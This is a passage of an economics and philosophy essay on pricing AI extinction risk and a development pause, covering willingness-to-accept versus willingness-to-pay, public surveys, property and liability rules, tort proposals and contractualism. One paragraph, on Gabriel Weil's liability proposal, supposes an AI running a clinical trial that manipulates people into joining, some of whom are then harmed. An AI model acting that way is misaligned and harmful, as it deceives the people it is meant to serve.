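Theory predicts a gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) of about 1 per cent for a 0.1 per cent risk, and almost none for a mug. The measured gaps are far larger. In a typical experiment, researchers give some people a mug and ask how much they want for it, then ask other people how much they would pay for one. Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 similar studies, on subjects including chocolates, hunting licences, nuclear waste sites and contaminated sandwiches. On average, WTA was 7.17 times WTP. The median ratio was 2.60, so a minority of very large ratios pulls up the average. Both figures exclude the largest ratio, 2,858, which came from the first round of an experiment on salmonella.

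The ratio of what people would accept to what they would pay was larger for goods less like those people buy in shops. It was highest for health and safety and for public goods, lower for ordinary private goods and lotteries, and lowest for choices about when to receive something. Studies in which people exchanged only money found no significant gap. This pattern suggests that protection from an AI catastrophe will be hard to price, because it is so unlike an ordinary purchase.

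Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt repeated the analysis with more studies in 2014 and found an average ratio of 3.28. The ratio was 6.23 for environmental goods and 5.09 for health and safety. They used the logarithm of the ratio, which reduces the influence of extreme results and probably explains some of the difference from the earlier average. The gap was smaller where people had experience trading the good in real markets.

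Economists still disagree about why people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler attributed the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it. Someone who owns a mug treats selling it as a loss. If loss aversion reflects what people really want, an analyst should respect it and measure harms by what people would accept to bear them. Others blame the experiments. People who name a selling price may start high out of habit, as they would at a market, and may not understand that an honest answer serves them best. When Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler gave participants training, paid practice and anonymity in 2005, the gap for mugs disappeared.

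Horowitz and McConnell's results make it hard to blame sloppy methods for the whole gap between what people would accept and what they would pay. The ratio of the two was much the same in experiments with real money as in hypothetical ones. It was higher when the procedure made honesty the best strategy, and lower among students than among the general public. A reasonable reading is that experience reduces the gap and careful wording alone does not, but nobody can get experience trading the risk of extinction.

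A ratio of 3.28 would reverse some results. On Jones's baseline curve, a programme that spends 1 per cent of US GDP a year for ten years achieves only about a third of the risk reduction it needs to break even. It would just break even if the value of a statistical life (VSL) were 3.28 times the usual $10 million.

But multiplying the $10 million by 3.28 would be a mistake, because much of the evidence behind the $10 million comes from wage premiums, which are already a form of WTA. Thomas Kniesner, Kip Viscusi and James Ziliak compared American workers who moved to more dangerous jobs with workers who moved to safer ones, and found no significant difference between WTA and WTP. So theory seems to be about right for small risks in a market that workers know well. The large ratios occur with unfamiliar goods, and an analyst who wants to apply one to AI needs to measure it directly.

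### When the victim is known

The philosopher and economist John Broome made a deeper objection in 1978, in *Trying to Value a Life*. To illustrate it with an invented example, suppose a government plans a tunnel that will kill exactly one of the 1,000 people who build it. Each worker would accept $10,000 for a one-in-a-thousand risk, so compensation totals $10 million, and a tunnel worth $15 million passes the test. Now suppose a sealed envelope contains the victim's name. Once an official opens it, 999 workers need no compensation, but the other will refuse any sum, so the tunnel fails the test however useful it is.

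Broome thought opening the envelope shouldn't change the verdict, since the tunnel kills one person either way. If no compensation is enough for a known victim, the $10 million reflects only the workers' ignorance about who will die. He concluded that the compensation test can't put a finite price on a death.

Several economists replied that governments have to decide before anyone knows who will die. People accept risks of death every day when they drive to work or take a job on a roof, without agreeing to be killed. A worker who takes the $10,000 knows that somebody will die and judges the risk worth running. If every future victim had to approve a project knowing they would die, governments could build almost nothing, not even hospitals. This reply is convincing when workers choose the risk and receive the money, but weaker for a compensation test that requires neither their consent nor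 any actual payment.

An AI catastrophe would kill everyone or nearly everyone, so the envelope could reveal only whether it will happen, not who will die. The tunnel will kill one unidentified person among a thousand, but a 1 per cent risk of extinction doesn't mean that one person in a hundred will die. The reply from prior risk is therefore stronger here than in cases like Broome's, at least if people consent.

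Broome's argument is a bigger problem for a pause. Doctors could already name many of the people who would die during a year's delay. If AI would have cured some of them in time, those people are close to being known victims of the pause.

Concentrating a harm on fewer people also moves the two measures in opposite directions. The next table applies the formulas above to one expected death spread over different numbers of people, with payments added up over 40 years.

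| People exposed | Risk to each | Total WTP | Total WTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | $10.1 million | $10.1 million |
| 100 | 1% | $9.6 million | $10.7 million |
| 10 | 10% | $7.0 million | $22.4 million |
| 5 | 20% | $5.3 million | No sum is enough |
| 1 | 100% | $1.8 million | No sum is enough |

Willingness to pay (WTP) puts a lower value on each expected death as the risk is concentrated on fewer people, because a person facing certain death can offer only the money she has. A government that relied on WTP would prefer killing one known person to exposing 10,000 people to a tiny risk with the same expected deaths, which hardly anyone would defend. Under willingness to accept (WTA), the value rises as the risk is concentrated, which fits most people's moral views better but soon requires compensation that nobody could pay.

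### What would people accept in return for a pause?

There seems to be no survey of what patients, workers or investors would want in exchange for a pause, but the same formulas give a rough estimate. For a healthy person who has 40 years left and would gain ten more from AI, a one-year worldwide delay shortens expected remaining life by about 0.15 per cent, since she has only a small chance of dying during the delay. She would want just under $400 a year in compensation, the same amount she would want for bearing a 0.15 per cent risk of extinction.

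The position is very different for a patient with a fatal disease who would live 20 more years if a cure arrived on time, but only two if it arrived a year late. He would pay up to 80 per cent of his consumption to prevent the delay, about $900,000 over the 20 years, but no sum would persuade him to accept it. In this model, no sum could compensate anyone who stands to lose more than about 18 per cent of his remaining life, whether from a delay or a catastrophe. If the analyst simply added up everyone's demands, a few such patients could block any pause. Everybody would also refuse, for any sum, a launch with a 20 per cent risk of extinction.

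Supporters of a pause can object that no particular patient knows AI would have saved him. That uncertainty does lower the compensation he would demand. But if the cure had only a one-in-ten chance of arriving in time, he would expect to live 3.8 years without a pause and two years with one, still a loss of nearly half. His expected loss would have to be much smaller before money could make up for it. He would demand much less if the cure were likely to come late or fail, or if weaker AI could find it during the pause.

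Lost income is easier to compensate. A worker whose $2,000 pay rise arrives a year late should accept about $2,000, and an investor who loses $10,000 on AI shares should accept $10,000, because money can fully replace lost money. Using WTA instead of WTP for these losses therefore adds almost nothing to the economic cost of a pause. An analyst also has to avoid counting transfers as losses. If only one company pauses, its shareholders may lose roughly what its competitors' shareholders gain.

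Some workers would want the pause and might pay for it. A translator who expects AI to take her $50,000-a-year job, and who could earn $30,000 elsewhere, would pay nearly $20,000 to keep it for another year. If she thinks of the job as hers, she may want considerably more than that to give it up. An analyst who asks investors what they would accept but asks translators what they would pay therefore favours the investors. The right question for each group depends on who holds the entitlement.

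### Adding a risk or waiting to remove one

The wording of a choice about timing can have the same effect. Suppose a company could launch a system in 2030 with a 5 per cent risk of extinction or in 2031 with a 4.9 per cent risk. If everyone expects a 2031 launch, launching in 2030 means adding 0.1 percentage points of risk to gain a year. If everyone expects a 2030 launch, launching in 2031 means waiting a year to remove 0.1 points. Many people would probably refuse to change the date in either case, though the two options are the same in both.

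Loss aversion can explain this, but wealth can't, because the gap in the example above is only 1 per cent for a risk of 0.1 points. Suppose someone's WTA, measured in time, is three times her WTP. She would wait a year to remove 0.3 points of risk, but would need to gain a year for every 0.1 points added. If the difference in risk between the two dates is between 0.1 and 0.3 points, she prefers whichever date she already expected.

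There may also be a moral reason. Many people think it is worse to kill than to fail to save. Adding a risk of extinction to launch sooner looks like doing something to people, whereas waiting lets them die of diseases that nobody caused. But the company creates a risk of about 5 per cent whenever it launches, so this reasoning supports caution about launching at all more than it supports treating 2031 as the natural date and 2030 as a departure from it.

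The numbers don't justify both refusals either. For existing people, a 0.1-point cut in risk is too small to justify a year's wait under either description of the choice. The break-even cut is 0.15 points if AI adds ten years to each life and 0.76 points if it ends all deaths. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would reach the opposite answer under both descriptions. An analyst should therefore ask the question both ways. If the answers differ, the respondents' attachment to a date is affecting them, and a company can exploit that attachment by announcing an early date.

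In online debates about AI, guesses at how much extra risk the public would accept to get the benefits a year sooner range from about 0.01 to 1 percentage point. This hundredfold range is too wide to base policy on, and surveys have so far narrowed it only slightly.

### What risks does the public say it will tolerate?

The most relevant questions come from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, an Australian survey of 933 people. Noetel (2026) paraphrases them in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Eighty per cent of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would still support a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1 per cent catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

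These answers show what people would give up for safety in years instead of money. A ten-year delay for 4.5 points of safety is 0.45 points a year. That is well above the 0.15-point break-even but below the 0.76-point one, so supporting the delay is sensible for someone who expects moderate medical benefits. As Noetel describes it, the question mentions the time but not the treatments or income that people would go without, and support might fall if those were included.

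The refusal of 20 extra years is more surprising. In the worked example, a person with 40 years left would accept a 1 per cent risk of death for about five months of extra life. The survey offered nearly 50 times that, plus a stable climate, and half of respondents still said no. Some may not have believed the offer. Others may have been thinking about their children or about strangers who had no say, whom the example leaves out. Or they may not regard survival as something to trade, in which case a larger offer would change few minds. The result is strong evidence that adding up people's own life-years, as Bostrom does, misses something many of them care about, though it doesn't establish how much that is worth.

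In the same survey, 94 per cent wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which Noetel puts at a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year. Across the world's population, that is a yearly risk of about 1 in 55 million per person. Driving is thousands of times more dangerous, at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year for Americans, and people keep doing it. People evidently set a much stricter standard when asked how safe an industry should be than when safety takes their own time or money. But drivers choose to drive and feel in control of the car, so they could reasonably want a stricter standard for a risk that someone else imposes.

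American surveys also find a strong preference for caution. In an October survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a majority thought developers should either never build expert-level AI or build it only once they have confirmed that they can control it and make it safe. Fewer than one in ten fully supported developing it. Respondents set a condition instead of naming a price, so an analyst can't tell whether they would accept a remaining risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which is a reason to look closely at the survey's wording but not to dismiss the result.

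Other researchers have asked more directly about trade-offs in regulation. AIPI (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters from opt-in online panels in June, because earlier polls had rarely set the public's preferences against the drawbacks of each approach. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in seven countries on whether people want rules to put innovation or safety first, who they think should oversee companies, and whether they prefer national or international regulation. They used a conjoint design, in which people compare packages whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Adding a yearly tax to the packages would let researchers estimate willingness to pay (WTP) for safety.

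No known survey asks how much money people would pay for a stated cut in the chance of an AI catastrophe, or how much they would accept to bear the risk. Every dollar figure for this benefit, including Jones's, is extrapolated from other dangers.

### Why a money survey might not help much

The obvious remedy is to run a survey, but people's answers might barely depend on how much safety they are asked to value, a problem economists call insensitivity to scope. In a well-known American experiment of the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

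People also offer similar amounts for large and small cuts in their risk of death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) from such a survey is nearly arbitrary and depends on the size of the cut the survey describes. Suppose people offer $100 for any cut in their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The implied VSL is $100,000 if the survey describes a cut of 1 in 1,000, and $10 million if it describes a cut of 1 in 100,000.

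This is partly because people find small probabilities hard to picture. They may also be paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which feels much the same whether the cause saves 2,000 birds or 200,000. Limited budgets explain some insensitivity when the risks are large. In the worked example, WTP is only about seven times higher for a 10 per cent risk than for a 1 per cent risk. But most safety programmes could offer only cuts well below one percentage point, and for cuts that small, WTP should rise almost exactly in proportion to the size of the cut.

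The economist Jerry Hausman thinks the survey method is beyond repair. According to the OECD, he objects to its insensitivity to scope, the gap between WTP and WTA, and hypothetical bias, which is people's tendency to promise more than they would really pay. He suspects that respondents "invent their answers on the fly", and he would rather have no number than one from such a survey. On hypothetical bias, at least, the evidence is less damaging than he suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003) examined 28 studies that measured hypothetical and actual payments in the same way. It found a median overstatement of 35 per cent, well below the factor of two or three that many economists had believed. An error of that size is small compared with the uncertainty about how much any programme lowers the risk.

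One problem with asking for WTA is that many people refuse to name a sum. In one study of safety that Horowitz and McConnell left out of their analysis, 81 per cent of respondents said they would not accept the trade on any terms. Horowitz and McConnell kept two other studies that had excluded such refusals, so the WTA those studies report is too low. Such refusals are hard to explain in theory when the risk is small, since the same people accept small risks for modest rewards whenever they drive. They may be rejecting the idea that somebody else can buy permission to endanger them.

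A survey that asks people to value AI risk reduction in money would therefore need to test whether their answers depend on the size of the reduction. Researchers could offer one random group a cut in the risk from 2 to 1.9 per cent and another a cut from 2 to 1 per cent, each at a range of yearly taxes. At a VSL of $10 million, the smaller cut is worth about $10,000 a person, or $1,000 a year for a decade, and the larger one should be worth nearly ten times as much to people who can afford it. For the WTA version, researchers could offer separate groups a tax rebate for accepting the higher risk, and they should report how many people refuse every rebate instead of dropping them from the data. If the two cuts attracted the same support at the same tax, the survey would have measured how much people like the idea of AI safety, and an analyst would do better to keep using the VSL from wages.

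## Do people have a right not to be exposed to the risk?

Some people would not accept any amount of money to bear a higher risk of an AI catastrophe, because they think nobody may impose that risk on them. A right not to be exposed to the risk can enter a cost-benefit analysis in three ways. It can determine who would have to pay whom, and therefore whether the analyst measures what people would pay for safety or what they would accept to go without it. It can require developers to pay for the risk they create. Or it can forbid a launch even if the total benefits exceed the total costs.

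### Who would have to pay whom?

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argues that a court dealing with factory smoke has to choose which side may harm the other, because the smoke harms the neighbours and stopping it would harm the factory's owner. Coase therefore calls it a mistake to ask, as people usually do, only how the law should restrain the factory. The same choice arises with AI, because a launch endangers the public, while stopping it harms the developer and anyone waiting for a cure.

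In Coase's main example, a rancher's third steer would destroy $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops each year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, the steer costs him an extra $3 a year. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 a year to keep only two steers, which he gives up if he adds the third. The third steer costs him an extra $3 a year in both cases, so the herd ends up the same size whoever holds the right.

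That result depends on bargaining being free, which Coase considers very unrealistic. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When this costs more than the bargain is worth, whoever starts with the right keeps it. A farmer and a rancher can negotiate easily, but a one-minute conversation with each of the world's 8 billion people would take one negotiator about 15,000 years.

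Even with free bargaining, the outcome can depend on who holds the right. Coase's result requires, among other conditions, that people's wealth doesn't limit the values they can express (Medema 2020). A large risk of death breaks this condition. The average American in the earlier example would pay about $17,000 a year to avoid a 10 per cent risk, but would want $56,000 a year to bear it. Suppose that launching is worth $30,000 a year per person to the developer. That is too little to buy the public's consent if the public has a right to safety, but more than the public would pay to stop the launch if the developer has a right to go ahead. Each outcome is efficient given who starts with the right, so a government can't decide which right to grant on efficiency alone.

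### Three kinds of protection

A government also has to decide how to protect the right. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, describe three kinds of protection. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right has to buy it at a price its holder accepts, as with the sale of a house. Under a liability rule, others can take or destroy the right if they pay an amount that a court or government sets, as when the state takes a house to build a road. If the right is inalienable, its holder can't sell it even if she wants to, just as people can't legally sell themselves into slavery.

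| Holder of the right | Protection | Effect on a dangerous launch |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Property rule | The developer needs everyone's agreement |
| The public | Liability rule | The developer may launch, but pays for the danger |
| The public | Inalienable | Nobody may launch, even with everyone's agreement |
| The developer | Property rule | The public has to buy the developer out |
| The developer | Liability rule | The government may stop the launch, but compensates the developer |

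Property rules work badly with large numbers of people. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a park that 100,000 townspeople value at $100 each, on land that 1,000 owners value at $8,000 each. The park is worth $10 million and the land $8 million, so everyone could gain. But owners may hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference, and townspeople may understate how much they want the park, hoping others will pay. With 8 billion people, both problems would be far worse. Every launch would almost certainly be blocked if the public held the property right, and permitted if developers held it.

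Liability rules avoid this deadlock, but an official price can be wrong. Calabresi and Melamed use this to explain why the law doesn't simply charge thieves for what they take. A thief's willingness to pay an official estimate doesn't show that he values the goods more than their owner does. The law is more lenient with careless drivers, because a driver doesn't know in advance whom he might hit and couldn't negotiate with everyone on the road. A developer of dangerous AI is like the thief in that it knows whom it endangers, which is everyone, and like the driver in that it can't negotiate with them.

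Calabresi and Melamed think a ban makes sense when a harm affects so many people that nobody would pay the full price, because working out the price would waste money. They argue similarly for harms that nobody can measure objectively, and they mention environmental damage that later generations could not reverse. A 5 per cent chance of extinction fits all three descriptions, but a one-in-a-billion chance doesn't fit the first. If people everywhere value safety in proportion to their income, compensating the whole world for that smaller risk would take about $13 million, which a large company could easily pay.

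### The case that developers violate rights

Nobody has asked the world's population whether it accepts a risk of extinction from AI. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick holds that consent permits one person to do to another what would otherwise violate her rights. Cutting someone open, for example, is assault unless she has agreed to the surgery. A developer who launches a dangerous system without asking the people it puts at risk is more like someone who operates without permission.

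The law often allows people to harm others without their consent if they pay compensation, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Nozick observes that a rule allowing any harm with full compensation would in effect still forbid harms that nobody can compensate.

He also gives two reasons why full compensation may not be enough even when it is possible. First, it only makes the victim as well off as before, so the person who caused the harm keeps all the gain. Suppose a launch earned a developer $500 per person and people would accept $200 each to bear the risk. The developer would pay them $200 and keep $300. If it had needed their agreement, they could have bargained for some of that $300. Second, people fear some injuries even when they know they would be fully compensated. Someone who worries for years about an AI catastrophe that never happens is worse off for it, and a court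 is unlikely to compensate her.

Companies also can't cover the loss. At a VSL of $10 million, a 1 per cent chance of extinction costs Americans alone about $34 trillion. The owners of a $1 trillion company can lose at most $1 trillion as investors, so the same risk costs them $10 billion. For every dollar of expected loss that the owners bear, they impose about $3,400 on other Americans. The owners would die too, but that adds only a few lives to their side of the comparison.

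Developers can reply that nobody consents individually to the risks from power stations or aircraft overhead, and that governments accept these risks on everyone's behalf. This is a good reply when a government has examined a risk and approved it. But a national government can consent only on behalf of its own citizens, and most of the people endangered by an American or Chinese system live in other countries.

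### Paying everyone in advance

Under one proposal, "apocalypse insurance", developers would buy the right to endanger people by paying everyone at risk before launching a system. Ordinary liability insurance can't serve this purpose, because an insurer could sell cover against extinction very cheaply, knowing that it would never have to pay a claim.

The next table gives estimates of that price, based on a VSL of $10 million for Americans and scaled to income elsewhere. The entry for the largest risk is based on the earlier worked example, in which no amount of money compensates for a chance of death above about 18 per cent.

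| Risk of extinction | Payment to an average American | Payment to the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 | $13 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1.3 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | At least $100,000 | At least $130 trillion |
| 1 in 5 | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |

Compensating people for a 1 per cent risk would therefore cost more than the world produces in a year. Developers could pay with shares in AI's future earnings, but it is difficult to work out how much of that value is theirs to offer. If a rival could launch a safer version a year later, the first developer adds only a year's benefits, and arguably shouldn't offer shares in the rest. The cost would also be much larger if developers had to compensate future generations.

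The scheme's main attraction is that a developer who made its system ten times safer would owe about a tenth as much, without any regulator telling it how to reduce the risk. Its main weakness is that somebody has to decide how large the risk is. The estimates of AI risk discussed earlier run from below 1 per cent to above 20 per cent. At those levels the payment would range from enormous to unaffordable, so in practice the scheme would work as a ban. Its author doesn't expect governments to adopt it and favours a worldwide halt that states enforce.

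### Damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that victims could not obtain compensation. He would therefore have courts make developers pay for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller accident reveals that they took it.

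His plan has two parts. The first is strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. American courts already apply it to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, as Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?*. In most other cases, victims have to prove carelessness, and courts ask only narrow questions about it. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Under that approach, a developer who ran all the usual safety tests would probably escape liability, even if nobody knew how to make the system safe.

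The second part is punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. Weil gives the example of an AI that runs a clinical trial and can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer would compensate these patients for their injuries and also pay for the risk that an AI which deceives people could have done something far worse.

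In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan, Weil illustrated the calculation with a system that might have a 0.01 per cent chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Those odds amount to about 8,100 expected deaths, or $81 billion at $10 million per death. If the system also had a one-in-ten chance of causing a near miss, a court would have to award $810 billion after the near miss for the developer's expected liability at launch to be $81 billion.

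Few companies could pay $810 billion. Weil told Filan that insurance policies now tend to cover at most around $10 billion, though his paper assumes that insurers could eventually cover $1 trillion. These limited payments can cover more of the danger when there are more near misses for each catastrophe. The table shows the largest disaster that developers would fully pay for, again at $10 million per death.

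| Most that a developer can pay | 10 near misses per catastrophe | 1,000 near misses per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |
| $1 trillion | 1 million deaths | 100 million deaths |

Even in the most favourable case, developers would pay for only about an eightieth of the expected loss from extinction. The proposal could still make them more careful, especially about smaller disasters. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need to require approval before release, as they do for drugs.

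Developers might also remove small, visible failures without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would set damages highest where preventing the small harm would also help prevent the large one. US law would also have to change, because courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far these damages can exceed the victim's compensation. By February 2026, Weil was also proposing that developers carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to Harvard College (2026).

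Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers put other people at risk. His argument is convincing for accidents that leave a solvent company and a working court, but his critics seem to be right about extinction, which would leave neither.

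### If every risk violates rights, nobody can drive

A right against all risk would forbid almost everything. Roughly one in every eight million ten-mile car trips in the United States ends in a death, and drivers don't get permission from the people they pass. Calabresi and Melamed note that if drivers had to buy in advance the right to injure someone in an accident, the cost of negotiating would end many worthwhile activities. Nozick recognised that risk is a serious problem for any theory of natural rights. If killing someone violates her rights but imposing a tiny chance of death on her doesn't, defenders of the theory have to explain how high the chance must be before it does.

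One answer is that people have a right not to be exposed to risks above some threshold, such as one in a million, but no right against smaller ones. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, objects that nobody has found a credible way to derive the number, and that a fixed limit ignores the benefits of taking the risk. Such a limit would allow a risk slightly below it for the sake of a video game, but forbid one slightly above it even if taking that risk would cure cancer. A developer could also divide a dangerous project into many steps, each with a risk just below the limit.

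These are good objections to thresholds in general, but they matter less for AI. A regulator can apply the limit to a whole project or industry instead of to each step. And even the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 is 3,800 times one in a million, so anyone who accepts it doesn't need to know exactly where the threshold lies.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that exposure is permissible as part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving can pass this test because most people who face danger from other people's cars also travel by road, or at least eat food that arrives by lorry. Hansson rejects the usual method of weighing total risks against total benefits, because it lets large gains to some people justify endangering others who gain nothing.

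AI development is less reciprocal than driving, since a few companies endanger billions of people who can't endanger them in return. It could still be acceptable on Hansson's view if the benefits reached everyone. For a person with 40 years left, about five extra months of life make up for a 1 per cent risk of death. But a farmer whose village has no clinic might never receive the new medicine that provides those months. To justify a launch on this view, a developer would have to guarantee that people like him shared in the benefits, however large the profits elsewhere.

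### What could each person accept in advance?

Under T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, rather than by adding everyone's gains and losses together. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, applies this test to people's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. In an example adapted from his paper, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Frick's approach favours the riskier vaccine because it is the better bet for every child, even though about 1,000 will die.

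This justifies driving, and it could justify some AI launches. If success added 20 years to every life, even a person with 60 years left would gain about 19 years on average at a 1 per cent risk of extinction, so she would have no complaint. At a 30 per cent risk, the young would lose years on average and could object to the launch, while the old would still gain and could object to forbidding it.

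People who appeal to rights to defend a pause may find that contractualism counts against it. Suppose a one-year worldwide pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, and AI would add ten years to a normal life. A healthy person with 40 years left gains about five months from the pause, after allowing for the chance that she dies during it. The patient in the earlier example, whose cure would come too late because of the pause, loses 18 years, or almost two if the cure had only a one-in-ten chance of arriving in time without it. The pause easily passes a cost-benefit test in years of life, but contractualists compare complaints one person at a time, and the patient's is the largest.

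Contractualists could instead count only the harms that actually occur, but then most public policy becomes hard to justify, since somebody always suffers. If they count only people's prospects, it isn't clear how the theory differs from cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes this dilemma, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that a theory about prospects alone can't explain why society should compensate victims. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks that people have to live with. That seems sensible, though it leaves open how much weight each should get.

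### The developer's liberty

A pause also interferes with people's freedom. Researchers have a reasonable claim to study what they like, and companies to use the computers they own. This claim doesn't extend to putting other people's lives in danger, but a broad pause would also stop projects that endanger nobody. A government that halts all large training runs should therefore be able to explain why it can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

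A society that pauses frontier development might also owe AI companies compensation. Nozick thought a society could forbid activities that might harm others, but should compensate people for the disadvantage if they lose something important. For instance, if the law stops a person with epilepsy from driving, others should help with the cost of getting around. Even $100 billion in payments to AI companies would be small compared with the $34 trillion that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth to Americans.

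Paying companies to stop could encourage them to exaggerate their plans, a problem Coase noticed in his cattle example. A rancher who expects a payment for each steer he gives up may first threaten to keep a larger herd. Likewise, a company that expected compensation for a delay could announce an earlier or more dangerous launch than it intended. Fixing the payment in advance, based on what the company had already spent, would reduce that temptation.

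### Do patients have a right to a faster cure?

Someone who dies during a pause because a cure came too late has a more serious claim than a company that loses money. Supporters of a pause reply that failing to speed up a cure is not killing. The disease kills the patient, and he never had a right to the research that would have saved him. Nobody can sue a scientist for retiring a year before she would have discovered a treatment, or an official for turning down her grant application. On this view, a pause that delays a treatment doesn't violate anyone's rights, unlike a factory that causes cancer.

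Opponents answer that a government pause, unlike retirement, uses force to stop willing developers from producing a cure. If someone held a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation, most people would say the gunman had harmed the patient and would reject the excuse that the disease was to blame.

The surgeon example shows that blocking help can be a serious wrong, but force isn't the only thing that matters. A surgeon who walked out halfway through an operation would wrong the patient without using force, because she had taken on a duty to him. The example also assumes that the operation threatens nobody else. If the surgeon's equipment had a 5 per cent chance of blowing up the hospital, the other patients could stop her even though the man on the table would die, because his claim to treatment doesn't include a claim to endanger them.

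Patients probably don't have a right that rules out a pause when the danger is substantial. Their deaths still count in full in a cost-benefit analysis, because it considers what happens to people, not only who is to blame. The lack of such a right mainly affects how the analyst values the loss. If patients were entitled to the fastest possible cure, the analyst would have to ask how much money they would accept for a delay, and some would accept no sum. Without that entitlement, the analyst can use what they would pay to prevent the delay, which is large but finite.

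The argument about force also doesn't apply to delays that companies choose for themselves. When Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks, it acted much more like the scientist who retires early than the man with the gun.

### What follows for a pause

Suppose a developer could launch a system today with a 5 per cent risk of extinction, or launch it after a one-year worldwide pause with the risk reduced to 4 per cent. The result depends heavily on which right the law recognises and how it protects that right.

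| Treatment of the right | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No right, and only total years of life matter | Pause, because one point is above the break-even of 0.15 to 0.76 points |
| The public has to buy the developer out | Probably no pause, because billions of people can't organise a payment |
| The government may stop the launch but compensates the developer | Pause, at a modest extra cost |
| The developer pays everyone in advance | No launch at either date, because even the later one would cost over $500 trillion |
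| Courts award damages for near misses | The developer decides, and probably waits too little |
| Each person has to gain in advance | Launch permissible at either date if the benefits reach everyone |
| Contractualists compare individual complaints | Probably no pause, if a patient would lose years of life |
| Nobody may impose a risk above a low threshold | No launch at either date |

A strict right against the risk therefore does not support a one-year pause well. It rules out a launch at a 4 per cent risk almost as firmly as one at 5 per cent, so the pause would have to continue until the risk was very small or people had agreed to bear it. That is a conditional ban, and anyone arguing for it should say what would end it. The number of lives saved is a better argument for a pause of only a year or two, and supporters of such a pause can still use rights to decide who pays for it.

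## What happens to the total when a few people have extreme stakes?

Contractualists may reject a pause because of one patient's complaint. Cost-benefit analysts add up everyone's gains and losses, but an outlier stakeholder, a person or firm with a large enough stake, can still determine the total on its own.

### One investor against 990 people

Take an invented group of 1,000 people who are considering a pause. It would make 990 of them slightly safer, and each would pay $2,000 for that. Nine employees of an AI company would lose $100,000 each on their shares, and one investor would lose $5 million. The total is

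990 × $2,000 − 9 × $100,000 − $5,000,000 = −$3,920,000

The pause fails by $3.92 million, although 99 per cent of the group want it. Without the investor it passes by $1.08 million, so if his stake is larger than that amount, the pause fails.

Rejecting the pause passes the compensation test because the investor could pay each of the 990 people $2,000 to go without it and still be about $3 million better off. If he did pay, they would have little to complain about. But the test doesn't require payment, and without it the 990 bear a risk for the benefit of ten people.

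Now suppose the public is entitled to safety, so the analyst asks how much money people would accept to bear the risk. Of the 990, 989 would accept $2,000 each, but one would refuse any sum, as some people do when a risk is large or when they object to the trade. The investor and the employees could easily compensate the 989 but not the last person, whose refusal blocks development for everyone. If a dying patient would also refuse any sum to accept a pause, the analyst has an infinite loss on both sides and cannot calculate a total, so whichever option people already expected is chosen by default.

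### Who has extreme stakes in AI?

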